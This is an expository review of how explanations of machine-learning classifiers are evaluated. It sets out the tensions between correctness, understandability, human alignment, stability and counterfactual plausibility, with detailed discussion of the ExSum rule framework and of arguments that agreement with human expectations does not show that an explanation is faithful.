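# How the understandability of explanations relates to human alignment, robustness and counterfactual plausibility

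## Kinds of explanation and the properties they are judged by

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as film reviews into positive and negative, or loan applications into approvals and refusals. In machine learning, a training procedure adjusts a set of numbers, called weights, until the program's outputs fit a collection of labelled examples. The resulting model has no hand-written rules, and a person cannot simply read off how it works, even when it is small. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, trained a network with 941 weights to predict law students' first-year grades from just three facts about each student, while large language models have billions of weights.

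Researchers in explainable AI therefore build methods for producing explanations, which describe how a model arrived at an output, or what the output depends on, in a form people can use. An explanation can be wrong about the model, or accurate but useless, so researchers also study how to judge explanations. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) found 362 publications that proposed ways of scoring explanations automatically, and sorted the proposals into 41 groups of measures. The measures target different properties, and an explanation that scores well on one measure may score badly on another.

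### Attributions, counterfactuals and written explanations

A feature attribution gives each part of an input (a word, a pixel, a column of a table) a number for its influence on the model's output. *ExSum* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022) shows one for a positive film review, in which "memorable" gets 0.48 and "for" gets −0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1. SHAP computes these numbers by hiding words in many combinations and averaging how far each word shifts the prediction. For images, a common choice is the input gradient, the direction in which a small change to the pixels alters the output fastest. Researchers often display it as a map over the picture.

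A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the input that would have made the model give a different, specified output. Wachter and colleagues give the example of an applicant who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 a year and would have been offered one at £45,000. The applicant can act on this explanation without knowing anything about the model's weights, but it doesn't show whether their age or address also mattered.

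Written explanations give reasons in ordinary sentences. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) uses the example of fact-checking the claim that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the United States. An attribution might pick out "Rodney", "California" and "USA". A written explanation can connect them by stating that the riots happened in Los Angeles County, which is the most populous county. Some systems write the explanation after choosing an answer, others before. Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, also serves as an explanation, although researchers introduced it mainly to improve performance.

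The kinds of explanation overlap, because a language model can also write a counterfactual about its own prediction. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that rates a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 as at high risk of heart disease. When asked what would have to be different for the prediction to change, the model replies that it would have predicted low risk if his blood pressure had been 110. Anyone can check that reply by running the model again on the altered patient, which makes it easier to check than most prose explanations.

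### Correctness, and what can occur without it

Correctness, which many papers call faithfulness or fidelity, is how accurately an explanation describes what the model does. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately the explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. Nobody can observe that process directly, as Sun points out, so researchers rely on indirect tests. In one test, they delete the words that an attribution ranks highest and check whether the model's confidence drops.

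Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, turned this idea into a formula. Write f for the model, Φ(x) for the attribution at input x, and I for an amount subtracted from the input. Multiplying each feature's change by its score and adding up the results gives I·Φ(x), a forecast of how far the output will move. Infidelity is the average squared gap between that forecast and the actual movement:

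infidelity = E[ ( I·Φ(x) − ( f(x) − f(x − I) ) )² ]

The average (E) covers whichever changes the experimenter considers meaningful, so the score depends on that choice. Counterfactuals need no such formula, because counterfactual success is simply whether the model makes the target prediction when run on the changed input.

Understandability is how readily people can draw accurate general conclusions about the model from its explanations. This definition assumes that the explanations are correct, which they may not be. Zhou and colleagues give the extreme case of a method that assigns every word a score of zero. Its explanations are as easy to understand as possible but completely wrong. They always predict no change in the output, so the infidelity equals the full squared change. Zhou and colleagues place the literal trace of the model's computation at the opposite extreme, since it is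 as correct as an explanation can be but about the least understandable.

Human alignment is agreement between an explanation and what people expect or would mark as important. Researchers often measure it by asking annotators to highlight the words that justify a label and comparing these with the words the explanation highlights. Jacovi and Goldberg describe how an explanation can be aligned without being correct. If one trains a separate text generator on human-written explanations and attaches it to a classifier, its output will sound like a person's reasons but may have no connection to what the classifier did.

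Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) found a milder version of the same pattern in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*. They asked ten language models to edit texts so that the models' own verdicts would flip. When the prompts had the models first name the evidence behind the original verdict, the edits fell more often on words that annotators had marked and left more of the text intact, but they flipped fewer verdicts. Kalyvas and colleagues suspect that such edits follow the structure of the prompt more than the model's decision process.

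Explanation stability means that similar inputs receive similar explanations. Yeh and colleagues measure instability as the largest change in the attribution when the input moves by no more than a set distance. A constant explanation, which gives every input the same scores, is the best possible by this measure, but Yeh and colleagues call it vacuous.

Counterfactuals are also judged by closeness, which is how small the change from the original input is, and by counterfactual plausibility, which is how realistic or natural the changed input is. Mayne and colleagues found many counterfactuals that were close but not correct. They had seven language models predict from age and education whether a person earned more than $50,000, and then write counterfactuals for their own predictions. On average, 97% of the counterfactuals succeeded when the models could change the input freely, but 36% did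 when the models had to make the smallest change that would work. The failed edits were typically too small to change the prediction. Because the prompts also listed the feasible range of each feature, a failed counterfactual could describe an ordinary person, close to the original one, and still be wrong about what the model would predict.

### The standard objective for counterfactuals

Many methods for computing counterfactuals descend from an optimisation problem that Wachter and colleagues posed in 2017. In the form in which Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, restate it, the task is to find the changed input x′ that minimises

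ℓ( f(x′), y′ ) + C · d(x, x′)

Here x is the original input and y′ is the target output. The loss ℓ measures how far the model's output on x′ is from the target, and d measures how far x′ is from x. The positive number C sets the weight of d relative to the loss. A large C keeps x′ near x, but the search may end without changing the prediction. With a small C, the search reaches the target, but x′ may end up far from x.

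Wachter and colleagues originally put the weight on the loss, minimising λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′). For a fixed weight and the same squared loss, this is the same problem with C = 1/λ. But they also raise λ gradually until the output is close enough to the target. This makes reaching the target almost a requirement, with distance used to choose among the inputs that reach it.

They suggest measuring distance by dividing the absolute change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation (the median gap between individual values and the middle value), then adding up the results. If this deviation were £10,000 for income, the rise from £30,000 to £45,000 would add 1.5 to the distance. The division makes features with different units comparable. Summing absolute changes also tends to produce counterfactuals that alter only a few features, which makes them easier to communicate.

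The objective doesn't require realism, so the changes it finds can be impossible. For a law-school network, Wachter and colleagues used a plain squared distance to search for changes that would give each student an average predicted grade. The search returned values such as 0.3 and −1.0 for a race variable that can only be 0 or 1. When they forced that variable to 0 or 1, the search returned impossible grade-point averages instead, including −1.6 for one student and 8.4 for another. Rescaling the distance by each feature's spread brought the grades back into a normal range.

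Kuhl and colleagues describe a more general remedy, which is to minimise the same expression over only those x′ in a set of plausible inputs. Some methods define this set as the regions where the training data are dense. In their own study, Kuhl and colleagues allowed only the training examples.

### Four ways to flip a restaurant review

Zhou and colleagues use an example to distinguish success, closeness and plausibility. The input is a positive review: "This restaurant is the best I have been, with especially great food." Each of four edited versions changes the prediction to negative.

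| Changed review | How it arises | Close? | Plausible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "best" becomes "worst", "great" becomes "terrible" | Editing the words that carry the sentiment | Yes | Yes |
| "Rude service!" | Looking up a review in the training data | No | Yes |
| "restaurant" becomes "resturant" | Inserting a typo chosen to fool the model | Yes | No |
| A string of random letters | Feeding in nonsense | No | No |

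Zhou and colleagues treat success in counterfactuals as the counterpart of correctness in attributions. All four counterfactuals are equally successful, because the model would classify each as negative, but they differ in what a reader can learn from them. The edit from "best" to "worst" links the classification to particular words. "Rude service!" shows only that the model classifies some other review as negative, which few readers would have doubted.

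Without further instructions, language models produce something very similar to that look-up. Mayne and colleagues asked o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, to change a house's details so that the model would predict a price above $1.5 million. In 46% of cases, it answered with the largest house the dataset allowed, which had five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet.

The misspelt review is an adversarial example, an input altered slightly so that the model errs. It explains almost nothing about why the model classified the original review as positive, but it reveals a real weakness, and a developer might learn more from it than from the tidy edit.

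### Three words with two meanings

The literature has no settled vocabulary, and three common words cause most of the trouble.

"Plausibility" can describe an explanation or a counterfactual. Jacovi and Goldberg use it to mean how convincing an explanation is to people, and *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that this does not depend on whether the model was right or the explanation faithful. In work on counterfactuals, it means that the changed input is realistic. Dembinsky and colleagues group measures of both under one heading, but evidence about one does not carry over to the other, so this report calls the first "human alignment" and the second "counterfactual plausibility". Kuhl and colleagues further divide counterfactual plausibility into computational plausibility and plausibility to people. A counterfactual that is computationally plausible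 because it resembles the training data may not seem plausible to people, who also judge it by how little it departs from what actually happened.

"Robustness" can describe a model or an explanation. Model robustness means that small, deliberately chosen changes to the input do not alter the prediction. Explanation stability concerns only whether the explanation changes. Either can occur without the other. A prediction may stay the same while its attribution map changes, and an attribution that is always the same is stable even if the model is erratic. Dembinsky and colleagues call the stability of explanations "continuity" to avoid confusing the two. The two may still be connected in practice. Yeh and colleagues discuss training the model on adversarial examples as one way to make gradient attributions both more stable and more correct.

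Zhou and colleagues use "validity" in two senses in the same paper, one for rules and one for counterfactuals. In their ExSum framework, people write rules about attributions, for instance that words such as "the" score near zero. A rule's validity is the share of the attributions it covers that fall in the predicted range. A counterfactual is valid if it gets the target prediction. Kalyvas and colleagues measure this same success as a flip rate but call it "faithfulness".

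Researchers disagree about how the properties fit together. Zhou and colleagues treat human alignment, explanation stability, closeness and counterfactual plausibility as aspects of understandability, which they distinguish from correctness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that agreement with human judgement is not evidence of correctness, and that tests of correctness should not involve human judgement. Other researchers attribute part of the conflict to the models themselves, and argue that a model trained to withstand small adversarial changes to its input yields explanations that are more stable, more realistic and closer to what people expect.

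## The view that the properties are all forms of understandability

People who read an explanation of one prediction usually want to know how the model will behave on other inputs. A developer who sees that "memorable" pushed the model towards a positive verdict on one film review may conclude that positive words generally do the same. Even a correct explanation can mislead someone who generalises badly from it, so Zhou and colleagues propose a framework, ExSum (short for "explanation summary"), in which people state the generalisation as a rule and measure how often it holds. They argue that human alignment, explanation stability, closeness and counterfactual plausibility are all worth having because each makes explanations easier to generalise from.

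*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) gives the example of a doctor who reads SHAP scores as a guide to what would happen to a patient if the highlighted feature changed. The doctor is forming a belief about how the model behaves on a different input. Without further assumptions, the explanation doesn't justify this belief, because models that behave quite differently on nearby inputs can share the same explanation.

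People who use explanations to predict a model's output on new cases have had mixed results. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) reports a user study of image classifiers. Saliency maps, which are attributions drawn over a picture, helped participants learn about some image features the network was sensitive to, but helped them very little in predicting its output on new images. In *Incremental XAI* (2024), participants estimated an AI system's outputs in dollars. Explanations of single cases helped while participants could see them, but participants could not apply what they had learned to cases without explanations. Explanations of intermediate scope, each covering a group of cases, worked better for that.

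*Techniques for Interpretability and Transparency of Black-Box Models* (Zhou, 2023), a doctoral thesis that includes the ExSum work, uses two extreme models to show that a correct explanation isn't always understandable. One is a hashing function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of bits from which nobody can recover the file. An attribution method could correctly establish whether flipping each of the 8.4 million bits in a one-megabyte file would flip each of the 128 output bits, but a person who read all those scores would still have no idea what kinds of files lead to what kinds of outputs. The other model is the linear formula y = 10x₁ + 5x₂ + 3. Many methods would correctly score the two inputs at 10 and 5 wherever they were applied, so a single explanation reveals nearly everything about the model. Zhou infers that understandability depends much more on the model than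 on the explanation method, and expects neural networks to lie somewhere between the two extremes.

### How ExSum turns a reading into a rule

ExSum works with the smallest piece of an explanation, which Zhou and colleagues call a fundamental explanation unit. For a text classifier, a unit is one word in one input, with its attribution and context. The same word in two reviews therefore makes two units. Because the context is part of the unit, a rule can refer to the word's part of speech, its usual sentiment, or the label the model predicted for the whole text.

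Each rule consists of two functions. The applicability function a(u) equals 1 if the rule covers the unit u, and 0 otherwise. It might equal 1 for "not", "no" and "nothing". The behaviour function b(u) gives the range in which the attribution e(u) should fall, such as −1 to 0.002. This range can be the same for every word the rule covers or depend on the word's context.

Three measures then describe the quality of the rule:

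coverage = P( a(u) = 1 )

rule validity = P( e(u) ∈ b(u) | a(u) = 1 )

sharpness = 1 − E[ P( e(u′) ∈ b(u) ) | a(u) = 1 ]

Here u is a random unit from the data, and u′ is a second random unit, which the rule need not cover. Coverage is the share of all words to which the rule applies, and rule validity is the share of those for which it holds. Sharpness is the probability that the attribution of a random word would fall outside the range the rule allows. It penalises empty rules. A rule that allows every value from −1 to 1 has perfect validity but zero sharpness, because no attribution can fall outside that range.

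Understanding a model usually takes more than one rule, so ExSum lets users combine rules into a rule union. When two rules cover the same word, the user can give one precedence. For example, "not" is both a negation word and a very common function word, and if the negation rule ranks higher, its range applies. A rule with the lowest precedence can cover whatever the others leave out. The same three measures apply to the union as a whole.

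### The "memorable" example

Suppose a reader sees that "memorable" received a score of 0.48 and concludes that similarly positive words receive about the same score. As a rule that predicts a narrow range of scores, this conclusion covers 1.6% of the words in the data. Its sharpness is 99.8%, so only about one word in 500 would land in the range by chance. Its validity is 3.1%, about fifteen times the rate expected by chance. The reader has therefore noticed a real pattern, but the rule is still wrong about nearly every word it covers.

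Widening the range to [−0.01, 1] raises the validity to 90.4% and lowers the sharpness to 28.6%. A wider range includes more of the words that the rule covers, which raises validity, but also more of the other words, which lowers sharpness. The size of this tradeoff depends on where the attributions lie. Most SHAP scores are close to zero, so a range that reaches zero includes many words unrelated to the rule.

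At 28.6% sharpness, 71.4% of all words would satisfy the widened rule by chance, and knowing that a word is positive raises the success rate to 90.4%. That is a useful gain, but the widened rule is weaker than what the reader first believed. It allows zero and slightly negative scores, so a positive word could have no influence at all and still satisfy it.

Zhou reports a starker case from the same model. A rule that places negation words between −1 and 0.002 has 89.5% validity and 65.1% sharpness. Raising validity above the 90% target would require an upper limit of 0.1, which would cut sharpness to 11%. Zhou and colleagues kept the narrower range.

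### Rules for a sentiment classifier

The model in these examples classifies sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Before writing their own rules for it, Zhou and colleagues tested how well people's usual ways of reading attributions work. They expressed several of these as rules, based on 1, 10 or 30 explanations, and scored the rules on held-out data.

People often fit a range to the scores they have seen. The range is correct for all of those explanations by construction, but its validity on new sentences was much lower. People also often interpret explanations according to their beliefs about how a sentiment classifier ought to work, and this did poorly too. With ten explanations, the only rule with a validity above 80% was one for stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of"), and its range was fitted to the scores in randomly picked examples. Prior belief is a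 bad guide even for these words. Most people would expect "the" to have almost no influence on a prediction, but only 64% of stop-word scores lie between −0.05 and 0.05.

Zhou and colleagues then wrote nine rules, making each range as sharp as they could while aiming for 90% validity. Their software helped tune the ranges automatically. The measures below come from the sentences they used to develop the rules.

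| Words covered | Predicted range | Coverage | Rule validity | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation words | −1 to 0.002 | 1.2% | 89.5% | 65.1% |
| Strongly negative adjectives | −1 to −0.06 | 3.2% | 91.6% | 83.5% |
| Strongly positive words | 0.01 to 1 | 5.1% | 91.9% | 40.0% |
| Other strongly negative words | −1 to −0.01 | 1.2% | 89.9% | 71.4% |
| Names of people | −0.06 to 0.1 | 2.4% | 90.9% | 28.4% |
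| Stop words | −0.07 to 0.12 on average | 47.5% | 90.8% | 23.5% |
| Words without sentiment | −0.15 to 0.15 | 17.1% | 90.0% | 15.6% |
| Weakly positive words | −0.11 to 1 | 15.4% | 91.2% | 11.3% |
| Weakly negative words | −1 to 0.05 | 5.7% | 91.7% | 31.4% |

On held-out sentences, the nine rules together covered every word, with 26.2% sharpness and 89.4% validity, about 15 percentage points above the roughly 74% validity expected by chance. Zhou concludes that the understanding these rules provide is crude and misses many subtleties.

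The average hides large differences between types of word. For strongly negative adjectives, the rule is right 91.6% of the time, compared with 16.5% by chance. For weakly positive words, it is right 91.2% of the time, compared with 88.7% by chance, so the rule adds almost nothing. Stop words, words without sentiment and weakly positive words make up 80% of the data, and chance does nearly as well as the rule for all of them. Learning the nine rules therefore helps a person understand mainly how the model treats a few emotive words.

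Writing the rules also corrected some first impressions. In the first few examples Zhou and colleagues looked at, the names of actors and directors had positive scores, but over the whole development set names had small scores, some of them negative. The researchers also noticed that negative words have more predictable effects than positive ones. Zewe (2022), in *Unpacking black-box models*, an article for MIT's news office, reports Zhou's guess that reviewers soften their criticism out of politeness.

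Less expectedly, the stop words' scores lean positive. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the way SHAP hides words, because a sentence without its "the" or "of" is ungrammatical, and the model tends to rate it more negatively. The rule has therefore uncovered a real bias in the model against bad grammar, although a person who only submits well-formed reviews might never encounter it.

### Rules for a paraphrase detector

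The second study used a model that decides whether two questions mean the same thing. The explanations came from LIME, which deletes words from an input at random and fits a linear model to the resulting predictions. Zhou and colleagues developed eleven rules on 500 pairs of questions and tested them on about 40,000 other pairs, where the union of the rules had 90.0% validity and 29.1% sharpness.

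One of their expectations was that a word that appears in both questions should receive a similar score in each, so the range for one occurrence depends on the score of the other. To reach 90% validity, the range had to extend 0.07 either side of that score when the model judged the questions different, and 0.18 when it judged them the same. Ranges were wider for "same" verdicts throughout, even for the question mark at the end. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the model answers "different" by default and that small changes to the wording seldom alter this, whereas it answers "same" only when every part of both questions fits together.

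Zhou and colleagues also compared their union with a simpler approach that gives each word its own range around its average score. At about the same sharpness, this approach covered 82.3% of the words in the test pairs, with 84.4% validity. It needed more than 2,000 rules, which they hardly regard as understanding.

### The argument that four properties serve one purpose

Zhou and colleagues use the distinction between understandability and correctness to make sense of the other properties by which researchers judge explanations. They argue that, for each property, the most correct explanation may score badly, so the property cannot be a form of correctness. They also argue that a high score makes it easier for people to draw general conclusions, which gives researchers a reason to want the property.

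Human alignment is the most contentious case. For images, researchers often measure it by how much the highlighted region overlaps with the pictured object. If a model identifies an animal by the grass behind it, a correct attribution map will highlight the grass and get a low score. Some researchers conclude that such tests are misleading. Zhou and colleagues agree that the tests don't measure correctness, but think people find explanations easier to understand when they match expectations. They suggest that if two methods are equally correct, the better-aligned one may be preferable.

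Similar reasoning applies to explanation stability. A model such as a decision tree may rely on different features on either side of a threshold, so a correct explanation has to change abruptly there. But people find it harder to see a pattern in explanations that change abruptly than in ones that vary slowly from input to input.

For counterfactuals, success takes the place of correctness, but a reader may learn very little from a successful counterfactual, as the four edited restaurant reviews show. Zhou and colleagues argue that closeness and counterfactual plausibility make it informative. A reader has to relate the changed input to the original, which is difficult if the two have little in common, and would not expect to meet an unnatural input. There are exceptions. A distant counterfactual may be clearer for a classifier that counts words, and an implausible one may be clearer for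 a classifier that makes mistakes when the input contains typos.

As these exceptions show, Zhou and colleagues treat closeness and plausibility as ways to help people understand the model rather than as good in themselves, so a developer may give them up whenever doing so teaches people more. The same would apply to alignment and stability. This is a coherent way to prioritize properties that otherwise compete, and it explains why researchers want all four even though none guarantees correctness.

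### What the measures leave out

Although they share a concept, the framework gives the unifying argument little direct support. None of the four properties appears in the formulas for coverage, validity or sharpness. Stability concerns how an explanation changes when one input changes slightly, while a rule concerns the spread of scores across a whole dataset. Changing a word might barely affect the scores within a sentence, yet scores could differ so much between sentences that no sharp rule would hold. Connecting stability to understandability would require comparing explanation methods that differ in stability but not in correctness, to see whether people can write better rules for the more stable ones. Zhou and colleagues did not run that experiment, or its equivalent for the other properties.

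Sharpness would also be an awkward measure for such a comparison, because it depends on how each method's scores are distributed. In the linear formula that Zhou offers as the model case of understandability, two rules, one for each input, predict the attributions of 10 and 5 exactly. But half of all attributions equal 10 and half equal 5, so a random attribution satisfies each rule half the time, and the sharpness is only 50%. For a method that scores every word at zero, the rule "all scores are zero" is always right but has a sharpness of zero. Sharpness works for comparing rules about the same set of explanations, but it doesn't show which of two explanation methods is easier to understand.

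The number of rules also matters, but none of the three measures includes it. For the sentiment model, giving every word its own range produced more than 500 rules, which struck about the same balance between validity and sharpness as the nine written by hand. They covered less than 60% of the words, but Zhou's main objection is that there are too many rules and they vary unpredictably. This objection is sensible, but it rests on qualities that the framework leaves to judgement. *CFIRE* (2025) notes that researchers who extract rules automatically often count them.

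Validity is also limited because it measures a rule's agreement with the attributions, not with the model. Zewe describes how a developer could test for gender bias by writing rules that male pronouns contribute positively and female pronouns negatively. High validity would suggest that the model is biased, but only if the attributions are correct. Separate experiments in Zhou's thesis suggest that they may not be. Zhou scrambled the labels of a dataset and then inserted artificial clues, such as watermarks in images, so that a model could only become accurate by using them. Several attribution methods failed to identify some of these clues as important. A rule that summarised such attributions could score very well on all three measures and still be wrong about the model.

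The results also depend on who writes the rules. Zhou and colleagues wrote their own, spending about three hours on each rule union, and they know both the models and the explanation methods well. They report finding no better pattern for the weakly positive and weakly negative words, but someone else might have found one. The sharpness of a union is therefore best read as a lower limit on how well someone could understand the explanations.

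*See What I Mean?* (2025) distinguishes understandability, which is a property of the explanation, from understanding, which happens in the reader and also depends on the reader's goals and knowledge and on how the explanation is displayed. ExSum measures the understanding that three experts reached, so it doesn't show how much of it a loan officer or a doctor would reach from the same attributions.

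### Programs that write the rules

Zhou hoped that AI assistance would speed up the writing, and later researchers have automated the step from single explanations to general ones. They have mostly built their own methods instead of using ExSum, although Zhou and colleagues released it as a Python package.

CFIRE combines attributions for individual predictions into rules that predict the model's label. Several rules may apply to one input and point to different labels, so *Improving Compactness and Reducing Ambiguity of CFIRE Rule-Based Explanations* (2026) adds a step that removes rules that contribute little or mainly cause such conflicts. Across 2,100 sets of rules, the reduced sets were smaller and less ambiguous, and agreed with the model as well as before. *ExplainReduce* (2025) takes many simple local models, each of which approximates the original near one input, and picks a few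 that together represent the rest. It measures coverage as the share of inputs that at least one chosen model explains well enough, which combines what ExSum treats separately as coverage and validity.

Other methods apply the idea to language models. For models that grade or classify text, *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (2025) collects the concepts that count for and against each decision, then merges and verifies them to form a general policy. *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?* (2025) uses SHAP scores to guide the search for rules, and checks the results against behaviours that the experimenters had planted in the model. This addresses a weakness of ExSum by comparing the rules with known facts about the model, not just with other explanations.

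Most of these rules predict what the model will output, whereas an ExSum rule predicts how much a word will matter. Zhou defends predicting a word's importance by arguing that some regularities, such as the similar scores of matching words in the paraphrase study, are hard to express in terms of outputs. ExSum also measured human understanding, because a person who writes a rule has at least understood that rule. Automation removes this feature, so if a program writes the rule, someone still has to find out whether people can use it.

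*Semantic Regexes* (2025) is one of the few works of this kind to try that. It uses a small structured language to describe what activates individual features inside a language model, and compares these descriptions with ordinary prose. In a study with 24 AI experts and 12 features of GPT-2, an early language model, participants had to write phrases that would activate a feature strongly and similar ones that would not. The structured descriptions generally enabled them to do so. Prose did substantially better for two features, whose structured descriptions were accurate but too minimal for participants to think of strongly activating phrases. In these two cases, the accuracy and brevity that a rule-based measure rewards were not quite enough for participants to do the task well.

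### Whether people generalise as the argument assumes

In the thesis, Zhou accepts that user studies should be the definitive standard for explanations, but notes that they are expensive and hard to design well. Zhou then co-wrote one, *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023), which gave people with experience of machine learning two tasks. They chose which of two image classifiers was more likely to be right about a picture, and predicted whether a classifier would change its classification if part of the picture was blurred. Before the tasks, they all studied 32 examples. Some participants saw saliency maps from one of two standard methods, and others saw none.

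Another group saw "oracle" explanations, which the experimenters built from simple rules so that pictures with the same answer mostly had the same pattern of highlights. These highlights had the kind of regularity that scores well under ExSum. If regular explanations are enough for people to generalise well, this group should have done clearly better than the group without explanations.

With the oracle available throughout, participants chose the right classifier 75.6% of the time, compared with 67.8% without explanations. On the blurring task, the figures were 68.1% and 56.9%. Neither improvement was statistically significant, nor was any other in the study. However, the sample was small and the margins of error were around ten percentage points, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

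Participants' written descriptions of the models are more informative. One of the two classifiers in the first task was a car detector, because the experimenters had mislabelled its training pictures. Of the participants who saw the oracle maps, 41.7% mentioned this kind of error, compared with 16.7% of those who saw no explanations. The effect was reversed on the blurring task, where the main pattern was simply that blurring did not change verdicts that no bus or train was present. This pattern was described by 83.3% of participants without explanations, 12.5% with the standard maps and 33.3% with the oracle maps. Im and colleagues suggest that people who have a map for every picture concentrate on reading each map and miss patterns across pictures. Participants also interpreted the oracle maps in widely different ways, even though the rules behind them were simple.

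Research on how people read attributions complicates the case for human alignment in particular. *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (Yang, Folke and Shafto, 2022) proposes that people expect an AI to decide as they would, and interpret a saliency map by comparing it with the one they would have drawn. In a preregistered study, this theory closely matched participants' predictions about an image classifier. Alignment therefore affects what people infer, as Zhou and colleagues assume. But the theory covers wrong inferences as well as right ones. A map that resembles the one a person would have drawn will encourage them to expect the model to decide as they would, and they will be wrong if the model relies on the background of the picture.

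An explanation can also be easy to read and still lead people to generalise wrongly. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) tested people both on what an explanation stated and on what it left unspecified. Participants found explanations easiest to understand when they grasped the stated content well and misread the unspecified content. Since understandability requires accurate conclusions, these explanations were less understandable than they seemed. An explanation that matches expectations may also be easy to read but misleading. With Zhou and colleagues' own stop-word rule, for example, a reader who found near-zero scores for "the" and "of" natural would have had no reason to look further and discover the model's bias against bad grammar.

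## The view that agreement with people is no evidence of correctness

When a model relies on something people would not expect, a correct explanation will surprise them. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that agreement with people should play no part in judging whether an explanation is correct. They accept that convincing explanations have uses, but think it is dangerous to mistake them for correct ones. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend and an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. A convincing but wrong explanation may be the worst case, since the judge has no reason to doubt it.

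### The watermark on the X-ray

Zhou and colleagues describe a set of chest X-rays in which most of the images from patients with COVID-19 come from a hospital that specialises in pneumonia and carry a watermark with its name. Most of the other images come from elsewhere and have no watermark. A model could become very accurate on this dataset by detecting the watermark and ignoring the lungs.

Suppose someone explains such a model with two attribution methods. One highlights the watermark and the other highlights the lungs. Radiologists would mark the lungs, so the second method scores higher for human alignment, although it is wrong about the model. Anyone who chooses between the methods by this score will pick the wrong one and miss the warning that the model may fail on X-rays without the watermark.

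Real X-rays contain similar clues. *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018) reports that the metal tokens that mark left and right on an X-ray often appeared in a site-specific way, which made it trivial to identify the hospital system. Pneumonia was also much more common in one hospital system's test images than in the other's. A simple model that used only each system's pneumonia rate reached an AUC of 0.861. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.) If a network had learned to identify the hospital system from the tokens and predict pneumonia from that system's rate, a correct attribution map would highlight the tokens.

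Wang and Wang (2022) point out in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* that the problem is easy to overlook because it disappears when the model relies on the object that people would mark. Correct explanations then agree with people and wrong ones don't, so an alignment score ranks them properly. If the model relies on something else, correct explanations score badly and wrong ones may get any score. Agreement is therefore evidence of correctness only for someone who already knows that the model relies on what people expect, and people often want an explanation in order to find out whether it does.

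Wang and Wang demonstrate this with a linear model that recognises handwritten digits. Multiplying each pixel by its weight gives that pixel's exact contribution, so the correct explanation is known. Wang and Wang altered the weights of the top-left pixel so that it contributed the same amount to every digit's score, and more than any other pixel. Accuracy stayed at 79.51% and the explanation was still exactly correct, but the share of images in which the pixel with the largest contribution lay inside a box around the digit fell from 100% to 0%.

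In this example, the corner pixel adds the most to each digit's score, but it adds the same amount to all of them, so it doesn't affect which digit scores highest. Whether the pixel is "important" depends on whether one wants to explain the score or the choice of digit.

In a second demonstration, an untrained network with random weights classified 0.102% of a set of photographs correctly. After Wang and Wang made imperceptible changes to the photographs, the reverse of an adversarial attack, the same network classified 99.956% correctly. Unlike a trained network's attribution maps, its maps did not pick out the objects. This would lower the attribution method's alignment score, although there is no reason to expect a network that has never learned about objects to rely on them.

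### Why people cannot grade explanations for correctness

Jacovi and Goldberg have a more basic objection to human ratings. If people understood the model well enough to recognise a correct explanation, they would not need one, so their ratings can only measure how convincing an explanation is. For the same reason, people cannot write correct explanations in advance as a standard for judging others. The exception is when researchers build a model so that they know what it relies on, as Zhou did by planting watermarks in images.

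They also object to tests that depend on the task's correct answers, because these bring in people's views of what the model should have done. An explanation should be as accurate for a mistaken prediction as for a correct one.

Better decisions by users are not evidence that an explanation is correct, either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the model more when the highlights looked sensible, and would make better decisions because sensible-looking highlights accompany correct predictions. But the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

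In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks on X-rays from one American hospital, then examined 303,768 decisions per network at that hospital, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. For each decision, they measured how strongly the attribution map concentrated on the chest, compared with a map spread evenly over the image.

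At the training hospital, this concentration barely indicated whether the networks were right when they reported a disease. The probability that a correct report had a more concentrated map than a wrong one was 0.484 for a convolutional network and 0.524 for a transformer. In Hanoi, the probability rose to 0.618 for the convolutional network. An error detector fitted at the training hospital gave concentrated maps a slightly negative weight, so including the maps made the detector worse in Hanoi. The network's confidence was a better indicator of correctness in both places.

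The chest is large, so a map can concentrate on it and still miss the diseased area. A finer measure might do better. The study also concerns whether the predictions were correct, not whether the maps were. But it gives little support to the idea that a sensible-looking map at least indicates a correct prediction.

### How researchers measure agreement and correctness

Researchers score the overlap between an attribution map and a hand-drawn outline of the object in several ways. The pointing game checks whether the highest-scoring pixel lies inside the outline. Relevance mass is the share of the total attribution that lies inside it. A third measure keeps only the pixels above a threshold, then divides the area they share with the object by the total area the two cover. None of these calculations uses the model once the map exists. In their review of automatic measures, Dembinsky and colleagues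 class such scores as measures of agreement with human expectations.

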